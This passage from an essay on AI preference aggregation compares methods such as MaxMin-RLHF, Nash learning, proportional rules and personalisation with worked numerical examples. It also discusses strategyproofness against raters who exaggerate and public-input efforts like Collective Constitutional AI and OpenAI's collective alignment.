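Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a fixed list of responses and no penalty, the solution is a voting rule called a maximal lottery. It was designed for cases where majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Any single winner would be arbitrary, so the maximal lottery selects each response a third of the time. But if one response beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery always selects it, even if its margins are narrow.

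A minority can do worse under Nash learning than under ordinary RLHF. In the care-home example, where sixty raters put A first and forty put B first and A last, a pooled reward model gives the compromise, B, the highest score. Nash learning gives the forty their last choice, A, every time, because A wins both its contests by 60 to 40. Nash learning has two other merits, but neither protects a group that keeps losing votes. In research on distortion, it has the best possible guarantee on average welfare, and exact copies of a response don't change its result, though near-copies still can.

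### Raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the maximin objective to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They proved that a single reward model must fall short for some groups, under assumptions that include rewards linear in fixed features. The guaranteed shortfall grows as a group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. Their method has three steps.

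The first step sorts raters into groups by their choices. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one rough reward model for each. For every rater, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that each model assigns to that rater's choices, and puts the rater in the group whose model gives the highest product. If one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90%, the product is 0.50. If another gives them 30%, 60% and 40%, it is 0.07, so the rater joins the first group.

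In the second step, the algorithm refits each reward model to the comparisons made by the raters now in its group. It repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing.

The third step trains the policy. In each round, the developer calculates each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest one, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the opening example, a policy that gives A 90% of the time yields an average reward of 0.9 for the large group and 0.1 for the small one. The next updates therefore favour B until both averages reach 0.5.

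That third step depends on the zero point of each group's reward scale, which cannot be determined from comparisons. If the developer added 0.4 to both of the small group's rewards, the two groups' average rewards would be equal when the policy gave A 70% of the time instead of 50%. If the developer added 1, the policy would always give A. A developer could make the choice of zero point less arbitrary by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model, but that treats the starting model as equally good for everyone.

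The original experiments date from the time of GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, and they used artificial preferences. In the small experiment, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with a positive tone and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy text, while the maximin method produced text that was both positive and short. The maximin method succeeded, but the test was easy because a review can be both positive and short.

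In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated three pairs of rater groups with contrasting tastes and also judged the results on 50 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the Tulu model it started from, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | Judged by the first group's tastes | Judged by the second group's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin method | 56.6% | 57.2% |
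| One reward model, groups equal in size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The last row shows how badly a small group can fare under pooling. The maximin method's 12-point lead over that row is weaker evidence for the method, because the grouping step learned from 60 simulated users split evenly between the two groups. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and there the lead is about 4 points for the second group and 1 for the first. With 50 prompts, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

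Chakraborty and colleagues report that the single reward model's total accuracy fell from 69% to 57% as the first group grew from equal size to ten times the size of the second, but their total gives the two groups equal weight. Weighted by the number of people in each group, accuracy stayed at about 69%, because it rose from 67% to 72% for the larger group and fell from 70% to 42% for the smaller one. Pooling therefore served the average rater as well as before but served the smaller group much worse.

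### When the small group has too little data

The maximin method is meant to help small groups, but it learns each group's reward model from that group's comparisons alone. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The method served the two groups about equally well only when the minority made up at least roughly 20% of the data. Below that share, the minority's scores were well below those of a policy trained on its true preferences.

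Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has about ten times the error of a model fitted to all of them. Training then optimizes the policy for a score that poorly reflects the minority's preferences.

Mukherjee and colleagues start from the observation that groups usually agree about a lot. Someone who wants advice to stress family duty and someone who wants it to stress independence may both dislike rambling. Their reward model therefore has a layer that all groups share, which learns a small number of traits from everybody's comparisons. Each group then has its own weights on those traits:

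reward for group u = sum over traits of (weight that u gives the trait × amount of the trait in the response)

A small group needs to supply only enough data to set a few weights, rather than enough to learn from scratch what a good response looks like. The policy is then trained with the same maximin objective as before.

They tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% of its weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave 20% of their weight to a correct answer, but the majority gave the rest to brevity and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation. The figures are the minority's average scores, and the two tasks use different scales.

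| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: separate models | Mathematics: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

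The shared layer helped on reviews at every minority size. With a 1% minority, it closed 44% of the gap to the policy trained on true preferences. On mathematics, it helped for minorities of up to 10% but did worse at 15% and 20%, which would make sense if a group with enough data is better off with its own model.

Other parts of the mathematics results are harder to explain. With separate models, scores for a 5% minority were much lower than for a 1% minority, although the larger group had five times as much data. With the shared layer, scores tended to fall as the minority grew. Chance differences between training runs are a likely cause, so the exact minority size at which separate models become better is uncertain.

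The accompanying theory overstates the method's accuracy. It bounds the error in every group's reward in terms of the size of the whole dataset, but a group that supplied no comparisons would have no data to set its weights. Both experiments also gave the groups a common trait by design. If 1% of raters want grown children to take in their parents and nobody else's choices reflect that wish, the reward model can learn little about it from the shared layer.

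### Changing the weights, the scores or the training step

Other methods change one part of the usual procedure without using the maximin objective. The simplest change is to give each group equal weight. *Whose preferences?*, the study of comment moderation, tested this on judgments from 1,000 people. The researchers trained a classifier on each demographic group's answers and combined the classifiers with equal weight. This combination predicted the answers of people at the intersections of groups better than a single classifier that weighted every answer equally.

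The improvement may have little to do with fairness between groups, since averaging several models often improves predictions by partly cancelling out their errors. The same study found that a classifier trained on one group's answers usually predicted those answers no better than classifiers trained on other groups. Some groups' answers, such as those of people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever classifier was used.

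Giving each group equal weight also makes the result depend on how the groups are defined. In the opening example, the 90 raters and the ten raters each get half the weight. If the developer split the 90 into younger and older raters, people who value A would have two-thirds of the weight, although nobody's view had changed. The maximin objective doesn't have this weakness, because splitting a group into two halves with the same preferences doesn't change the lowest reward.

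Li and colleagues change the reward model's scores instead. Their method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), starts from a finished reward model and pairs of answers to controversial questions, written by a language model as if by members of different groups. It then fine-tunes the reward model to make this loss small:

(1 − λ) × average squared difference between the two answers' scores + λ × squared change in the model's parameters

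The first part moves the scores of the paired answers closer together, and the second keeps the model from losing what it had already learned. The agreement gap, averaged over nine demographic attributes, fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for a reward model based on Gemma and from 5.5 to 3.1 for one based on Llama.

The change substantially reduced the Llama model's accuracy, from 92% to 82% on ordinary chat, from 93% to 88% on safety and from 95% to 86% on reasoning. The model makes about two and a half times as many errors on reasoning, though Li and colleagues call the loss a slight compromise. They also tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which makes the results look better than they should.

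A more basic problem with the target, as Li and colleagues point out, is that a model trained on the first part of the loss alone could reach a perfect result by giving every response the same score. It would have no agreement gap because it would not agree with any group's preferences. They do report that agreement improved for groups the original model had served badly, so the method does not work only by lowering agreement for other groups. Still, training a model to give two invented answers equal scores is an indirect way to make it agree with real people's choices.

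A third place to intervene is the training of the policy. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "group" means a batch of responses to the same prompt and has nothing to do with groups of people. It rewards a response for beating the batch's average:

advantage = (reward − average of the batch) ÷ standard deviation of the batch

In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) propose P-GRPO, which replaces the batch's average and standard deviation with those of all past rewards for people with the same kind of preference. Suppose responses for a minority that is hard to please have earned 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a new batch earns 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. GRPO gives these responses advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so it discourages the first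 one. P-GRPO gives them 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which are all positive because each response earned more than this minority's past average.

On a test where the model picked which of four films a user watched next, P-GRPO was right 65.8% of the time and GRPO 63.8%. Training with ten clusters of users worked better than training with one. These results are averages over all users, so they are weak evidence that small clusters gained. The method assumes the developer knows each person's preference group during training, and the policy also sees information about the user. P-GRPO is therefore closer to a personalised model than to a rule for choosing one answer for everybody.

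### Giving each view its share

The proportional rule from the opening example is easy to apply if the developer knows what share of raters likes each response best. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal those shares exactly, since populations with different first choices can produce the same results in every pairwise comparison. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, found a way to estimate the shares without group labels.

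They ask for four properties. If raters move a response up their rankings, the policy should not give it less often. If everybody prefers one response to another, the policy should favour it. The other two requirements are new:

- **Proportionality.** The policy must give each group's favourite response at least some fixed fraction of that group's share of raters. A fraction of 1 means perfect proportionality, and 0 means that some group's favourite never appears.
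- **Limited manipulation.** A group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite only up to a limit that depends on its size, and it can never take over completely unless it includes every rater.

Pooled reward learning and Nash learning fail both of the new requirements. With two responses and a 51–49 split, an unconstrained policy trained with either method always gives the first response, but it always gives the second if two in a hundred raters switch sides.

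The algorithm uses one number for each response, its lowest win rate against any other. Everyone who likes A best will choose A in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed A's worst result. The policy then gives each response in proportion to that number:

chance of giving response i = u_i ÷ (sum of all the u's), where u_i is the lowest win rate of i

In the care-home example, A's lowest win rate is 60%, B's is 40% and the care home's is 0%, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Those are the shares of raters who ranked each response first.

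The estimate is less exact when there is a popular compromise. Suppose 45 raters like A best, 45 like B best and ten like C best. Everybody else ranks C second, and the ten are evenly split between A and B for second place. The lowest win rates are then 45% for A, 45% for B and 55% for C. The policy chooses C 38% of the time and A and B 31% of the time each. This isn't proportional to first choices, since only 10% of raters put C first, though many people would be happy with the result. The developer can use the sum of the lowest win rates to work out how far off the policy might be. The sum here is 1.45, so every group is sure to get at least 1/1.45, or 69%, of its share.

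Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee proportionality and always choose a response that beats all others head to head. They therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportionality towards choosing the head-to-head winner. The next table compares their method at its most proportional with a standard method (a pooled reward model for films, DPO for the language-model tasks). The win rate is against random choice for films and against the starting model for the language-model tasks.

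| Task | Proportional method: win rate | Proportional method: fraction of fair share | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: fraction of fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending one of 20 films | 60% | 0.49 | 78% | 0 |
| Naming a favourite colour | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Answers at different levels of expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Answers in different styles | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

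On the film task, which used real rankings from 1,297 people, the method did what the theory predicts but lowered the win rate by 18 points. The language-model results are less convincing. In the colour task, the worst-served group got only 9% of its fair share, even though the method was built to be proportional. In the expertise task, the method was hardly more proportional than DPO. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for these two tasks and sorted the trained model's answers into groups, so its mistakes may hide some of the difference.

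Even a perfectly proportional policy would leave many users dissatisfied. It ensures that each view appears, but it picks each person's answer at random, regardless of which view they hold. The ten raters who value B would still see A nine times out of ten, and the other 90 would sometimes see B.

### Missing labels, extreme groups and lower averages

These methods generally need information about groups or first choices, which developers may not want to collect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that privacy rules or cost can make labelled data unavailable. The algorithm by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem entirely. MaxMin-RLHF requires only a record of which comparisons came from the same person, so a random identification number is enough.

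That reply works for missing data but less well for sensitive data. The clusters that Sorensen and colleagues found in an opinion survey largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives, so a group inferred from answers can be as revealing as a label. Inferred groups can also be wrong, as the imperfect clusters in the PA-RLHF experiment showed. If an algorithm looks for two groups in a population with three, it may merge the smallest with a larger one, and a maximin objective cannot protect a group the algorithm has not found.

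The maximin objective can also give a small group a great deal of power. In the opening example, the policy gives B half the time whether the people who value it are ten in 100 or one in 100,000. A group's influence grows if it is hard to please. Suppose the ten value B at only 0.1 and A at 0. The two groups' rewards are then equal when the policy gives A 9% of the time and B 91%, and everyone's average reward is 0.09.

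A defender of maximin could reply that the example leaves out the best response. If both groups valued a third response at 0.7, such as suggesting a month's trial with the family, the maximin objective would give it every time, and neither group would fall below 0.7. I think this is a good reply, and finding such compromises is the strongest practical reason to use the objective. But maximin doesn't help when no compromise exists, or when a group wants something that a developer should refuse to provide. A developer can exclude those responses before applying any fairness rule, but then whoever decides what to exclude faces the problem instead.

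Another reply is to give the worst-served group extra weight, but not all of it. *MPO* (2025) describes multi-objective RLHF, which maximises a weighted sum of several rewards. But a weighted sum doesn't produce a compromise in the opening example. The policy always gives A if the 90 have more than half the total weight, and always gives B if they have less. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the change from A to B gradual.

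Nash welfare, which Halpern and colleagues mention as one egalitarian goal, behaves better here. It maximises the product of everyone's average reward and has no connection with Nash learning except the name. If the policy gives A with probability p, the product is largest when

90 × ln p + 10 × ln(1 − p)

is largest, which happens at p = 0.9. The result is the proportional one. It stays the same if the ten value B at 0.1 instead of 1, since multiplying one group's rewards by a constant doesn't move the maximum. A group of one in 100,000 would get B one time in 100,000. Nash welfare therefore deals with both troubles, though like maximin it needs a zero point for each group's rewards.

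Average quality can fall for two different reasons. The proportional rule lowers the average reward from 0.90 to 0.82 because it is meant to shift some satisfaction from the 90 to the ten. The drop in win rate for film recommendations is the same kind of loss, and anyone who objects to such losses is objecting to the idea of fairness behind the rule. But when FaRM makes a reward model worse at reasoning, everybody loses, because the groups have no reason to disagree about whether a proof is correct. That is an engineering fault, and a developer could limit it by applying the fairness term only to prompts on which groups are known to disagree.

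The size of the first kind of loss depends on how often people's wishes truly conflict. In the original MaxMin-RLHF experiments, the first group did no worse than under pooling, which suggests that many conflicts over style can be resolved with little loss. But those conflicts were simulated, and nobody has yet measured this loss with real raters who disagree about something that matters to them.

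### What if raters exaggerate?

Methods that distinguish between individual raters or groups give people a new reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose a developer fits a separate reward model for each of three raters and averages the scores. Two of them value A 1 point more than B, and the third values B 1 point more than A. The average favours A by a third of a point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third rater would honestly choose B about 73% of the time. If she chooses it 95% of the time instead, her fitted preference for B rises to about 3 points, and the average favours B.

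She only had to be more consistent than she really is, without lying about which response she likes. If she always chose B, her fitted preference would keep growing until something in the training stopped it. The anonymity of ordinary pooling hides minorities, but it also limits the effect of exaggeration, since one rater among 100 who make equally many comparisons can never control more than 1% of the votes.

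Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem in general. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximises average reward while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. For the second method, they construct a case in which one dishonest rater makes the policy almost worthless on average. The rater gains influence by claiming to care a great deal about a feature of the responses that nobody cares about.

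Under a maximin objective, raters gain by appearing badly served, and how they can do this depends on where the developer sets zero on each group's scale. Suppose both groups in the opening example have an honest score difference of 2 between the two responses, so that the policy gives each response half the time. If the developer sets each group's less-liked response at zero, the ten gain by understating their preference. Choosing B only 62% of the time shrinks their difference to 0.5, and the policy compensates by giving B 80% of the time. If the developer sets each group's favourite at zero and counts the loss from not getting it, the ten gain by exaggerating. Choosing B 98% of the time doubles their difference to 4 and raises B's share from half to two-thirds.

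Preventing all such gains severely limits the average reward a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters and no restriction on their preferences, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average reward, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

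Choosing a random rater's favourite is also safe from manipulation, but it can lose reward because it ignores second choices. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. The lottery never picks the compromise, because it is nobody's first choice, so the average reward is 0.1 instead of 0.99. Any rule that used second choices could find the compromise, but it would also give raters a reason to lie about them.

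These are worst cases, and milder protection has smaller drawbacks. In the method by Kim and colleagues, a group with a share w of the raters can never raise its favourite above (1 + w)/2 of the output. This limit is loose for small groups, since a tenth of raters could reach 55%. In the film experiment, though, a group that misreported gained less than 0.1 percentage points on average with a moderate setting of the method, compared with 1.2 points under Nash learning and 6.1 under pooled reward learning.

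Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the average with a median. Their method describes each response by a list of features and estimates the weight each rater gives each feature. It then takes the median weight for each feature, allows for uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible estimates, and trains the policy on the result. If three raters give weights of 1, 1 and −1 to advice that stresses independence, the median is 1, and it stays 1 if the third rater claims −3 or −300. The amount a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater.

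The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the policy must be able to change each feature without affecting the others, for example by making advice warmer without making it longer. The work is also purely theoretical. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that make honesty the best strategy, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this impractical in many applications.

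A median also protects minorities poorly. It doesn't depend on how far any rater is from the middle, which limits the effect of exaggeration but also the effect of a minority's sincere strong preferences. In the opening example, the median weights are those of the 90, and the larger group would still set them if the split were 51 to 49. Adding raters doesn't always help. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their policy approaches the best average reward as the number of raters grows, but only if the median approaches the mean. If 60% of people put a weight of 1 on independence and 40% put a weight of −3 on it, the mean is −0.6 and the median is 1, however many people the developer asks.

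## Should conflicting preferences be combined at all, and who decides?

A developer can give different models to the 90 people who value only response A (respect the father's wish to live alone) and the ten who value only response B (invite him to move in), instead of choosing between them. If the 90 always get A and the ten always get B, everyone's average reward is 1, which no single policy can achieve.

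Gârbacea (2026) argues for this route in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, because pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. Suppose 60% of users prefer direct answers to qualified ones, 60% prefer short answers to long ones, 60% prefer a formal tone to a casual one, and these preferences are independent. A model that follows the majority fully suits only about 22% of users, and about 6% get the opposite of what they want on all three.

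Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning some people gain and nobody loses, and cites gains of 15 to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text generation. These are averages, so they don't show whether people with unusual preferences gained as much as everyone else.

### Learning one user's preferences

Training a full model for every user would be very expensive. A cheaper approach keeps one model and learns a compact description of each user, called an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. In the simplest version the list has one number, w_u, and

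reward of response y for user u = q(y) + w_u × d(y)

Here q(y) is the quality that everybody agrees on, d(y) is how strongly the response stresses family duty, and w_u is how much the user likes that. A real system would have many such traits and, like SharedRep-RLHF, would learn them from everyone's comparisons. For a new user, the developer leaves q and d alone and finds the weight that minimises

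sum over the user's comparisons of −ln σ(reward of preferred − reward of rejected) + (w_u − w̄)² ÷ 2

where w̄ is the average weight among existing users. The last term keeps the estimate close to the average until the user's own choices outweigh it.

Suppose w̄ is −1 and B stresses duty one unit more than A but is otherwise equally good. A new user who believes in taking in elderly parents judges several such pairs and always picks the response that stresses duty more.

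| Comparisons so far | Estimated weight | Predicted chance that she prefers B | How often a balanced policy gives her B at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 40% | 17% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 57% | 76% |
| 10 | 1.24 | 78% | 99% |

Three comparisons are enough to reverse the advice she usually gets, because the model has only one number to learn.

### Who loses from personalisation?

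Before making her first comparison, this user gets B 2% of the time, while a typical user gets suitable advice from the start. Personalisation therefore works worst for people with unusual views who have supplied little data, such as new or occasional users. It also fails people who refuse to be profiled, and they may have good reasons for refusing. Gârbacea points out that a system can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from preferences that look harmless.

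Gârbacea considers this "cold start" an engineering problem and suggests that a model should ask when it is unsure what someone wants. This works well in the father's case, where one question about what the family expects could replace several comparisons. It works less well for people who don't know they are getting the majority's default and so have no reason to correct it.

Mistakes also matter more in a personal model, because pooling lets different raters' mistakes cancel out, while a profile built on three comparisons depends heavily on each one. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as those about style, are fairly stable, and that a system can treat the unstable ones differently.

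A more serious worry is that the model may reinforce what a user already thinks. After ten comparisons, the user above almost never sees A, so she has little chance to discover that she would now prefer it. Gârbacea accepts this risk but argues that shared models have the opposite fault. One study she cites found that essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after heavy use of language models. She takes this as a sign that pooled training suppresses variety, though a model's trained caution about controversy could have the same effect. She proposes satisfying each user's preferences while maintaining a minimum diversity of views, but somebody has to set that minimum for everyone.

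Some choices also affect people other than the user. Gârbacea would personalise tone, length and level of detail freely, personalise value-laden topics only with safeguards, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. A model shouldn't give a user instructions for making a poison just because his profile shows that he prefers frank answers.

The boundary is harder to draw in ordinary cases. The daughter asks for advice, but her father may have to leave his home. A model that has learned her views on family duty serves her preferences perfectly without serving his at all. So when I said that separate models give everybody a reward of 1, I was counting only the people who ask for advice.

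People also disagree about what the common rule should be. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what PRISM's participants wrote about their preferences and found that they disagreed about how strict a model's guardrails should be. Nearly everyone seemed to want truthfulness, but people meant conflicting things by it. Personalisation can therefore reduce the number of questions on which developers must combine preferences, but some of the most contested ones remain.

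### One answer for several sides

A model can give everyone the same response and still serve people who disagree, by presenting several views. It could tell the daughter why many people would respect her father's wish, why others would take him in, and what might decide the matter in her family. This approach has few drawbacks for someone who wants to think a question through, but it is less useful to someone who wants a recommendation. It also cannot settle whether the model should refuse a request, since the model must either help or not.

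Jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires developers to state whose views count. Their system, built for tasks such as judging whether an online comment is toxic, learns to predict each rater's verdict separately. The developer then describes a jury, for example one with more seats for the people a comment attacks, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of raters who match that description. When content moderators composed their own juries, 14% of the system's decisions changed.

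A jury's composition matters because random selection often leaves out small groups. If a tenth of raters hold a minority view, 28% of randomly drawn juries of twelve will contain none of them. Reserving six seats for them would solve that, but it would give a tenth of the raters half the votes. Jury learning makes this choice explicit but gives no rule for making it. It also depends on predicting each rater's judgments accurately, which is difficult for people who have rated few examples.

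Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard he calls "maximum equal approval", which doesn't depend on the size of each side. Under this standard, the model should give the answer that the same percentage of people on every side would approve of, with that percentage as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they think it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it.

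Stray arrived at this standard after rejecting two simpler ones. The first was to train a model never to change anyone's mind, which would require it to hide good arguments. The second was to have a model say only true things, but it can still mislead people by leaving out other relevant facts.

Suppose surveys of people who favour independence and people who favour family duty gave these results:

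| Response to the daughter | Approval, independence side | Approval, duty side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues only for living alone | 90% | 30% |
| Mentions both options briefly | 60% | 60% |
| Gives the best reasons for both options | 75% | 70% |

If approval must be exactly equal, the brief response is chosen, although both sides like the fuller one better. Stray also describes the procedure as finding the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. On that reading, the fuller response is chosen, because at least 70% of each side approves of it. This reading is better, and it applies the maximin objective to approval rates. Unlike rewards, approval rates have the same zero for everyone, so the developer doesn't have to invent one.

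But a side can still gain by withholding approval until the answer favors it. The developer must also decide what counts as a side. If one side thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, seeking its approval makes the answer worse. Stray acknowledges that the method won't always give ideal results and defends it as a democratic default for when nobody has more specific knowledge.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

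A developer can ask the public to help write rules that must be the same for everyone. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with constitutional AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment in detail.

The 1,002 participants were American adults sampled to be representative by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the recruiting company's tools could not track. They also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. This argument is weak because far fewer people may have both read about generative AI and discussed it.

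Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements it considered irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275. The statement that AI should report illegal activity was among those it removed as irrelevant.

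An algorithm then sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups. Each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose one group contains 90% of participants. If 95% of that group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, about nine in ten participants support it, but it scores only 0.48 and would fail the researchers' threshold of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and would pass, although fewer people agree with it. In effect, each group could veto any statement that fewer than 72% of its members supported.

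*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The veto partly answers that objection, but only for the groups the algorithm found. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and a minority making up 5% of all participants falls entirely within one of them. If that minority rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is 0.90 and the statement passes easily.

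A consensus rule also leaves out whatever people disagree about. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the statements that failed for lack of consensus included one that AI should put the common good above individual preferences and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. These are close to the two positions in the father's case. The public constitution therefore doesn't address the question, and the model's answer depends on its other training. The rule also doesn't help a minority that wants a special protection, because the minority can use it to block a principle it dislikes but not to add one the majority doesn't want.

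The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction to choose one kind of response over another. Merging meant an idea counted once, no matter how many people had proposed it. Anthropic's team debated this and was not sure it had made the right choice.

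### What the public's principles changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in which constitution they used:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
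|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's model was less biased and no less capable. Its answers to survey questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles about impartiality. People can want a model that doesn't share their opinions, so a poor match with a group's opinions may be what the group asked for, even though some audits of reward models treat it as a failing.

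The experiment doesn't show how closely the model followed its constitution, because the researchers had no direct test of that. The public also didn't decide how the principles should affect training. An early version of the model answered "hey" by apologizing for its earlier harmful replies. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data, and found that this weighting mattered much more than it had expected. It also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake, since a principle has little effect if no prompt relates to it. When principles conflicted, the model had to choose between them.

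The public also had no say in whether Anthropic would use the result in its products. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But the company itself issued Claude's current constitution, a document of about eighty pages published in January 2026. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls this frustrating, because Anthropic's own experiment had shown that public input was possible and gave different results.

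### OpenAI asks about cases

People can agree on a broad principle but disagree about what it means in practice, so OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked participants about specific responses. It had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and all had to read English. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each, and explained their rankings.

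OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a version of GPT-5 apply the document to rank the same responses. People agreed with GPT-5's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Like any average, the 80% could hide a group that the document serves badly. It may also be too high, because the model that applied the document had learned from human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

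Researchers and a reasoning model then looked for changes to the document that would reduce the disagreement, and sent proposals to OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic. Many participants wanted it to allow more content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. It postponed allowing erotica for adults, which participants had also supported.

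One reasonable argument for the refusal is that participants judged one response at a time, and someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored message may still object to ten million of them. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the wider risk changed their minds, and it didn't show them the final proposals.

Seven weeks after publishing the survey, OpenAI said it would allow erotic content after all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the decision by saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". That is an argument for letting adults choose for themselves, but it doesn't settle who should decide which choices to leave to them. OpenAI made that decision about erotic content both times.

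### From rankings to written criteria

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's follow-up, published the criteria behind people's rankings. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could write their own. The full version of the dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

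The full version's scoring rule gives each criterion a weight before normalisation of

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root greatly limits how much the number of raters affects a criterion's weight. A criterion that 16 people rate at 4 on average gets a weight of 8, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 gets a weight of 10. This protects views held by only one person, but it also rewards exaggerated ratings. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight at −10, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect, as if nobody cared about it.

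One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". A core criterion required the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would defend that criterion, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would find that strangers had settled the question by vote. Because the criteria are written down, such a parent can at least read this one and object to it, which is impossible with an ordinary reward score.

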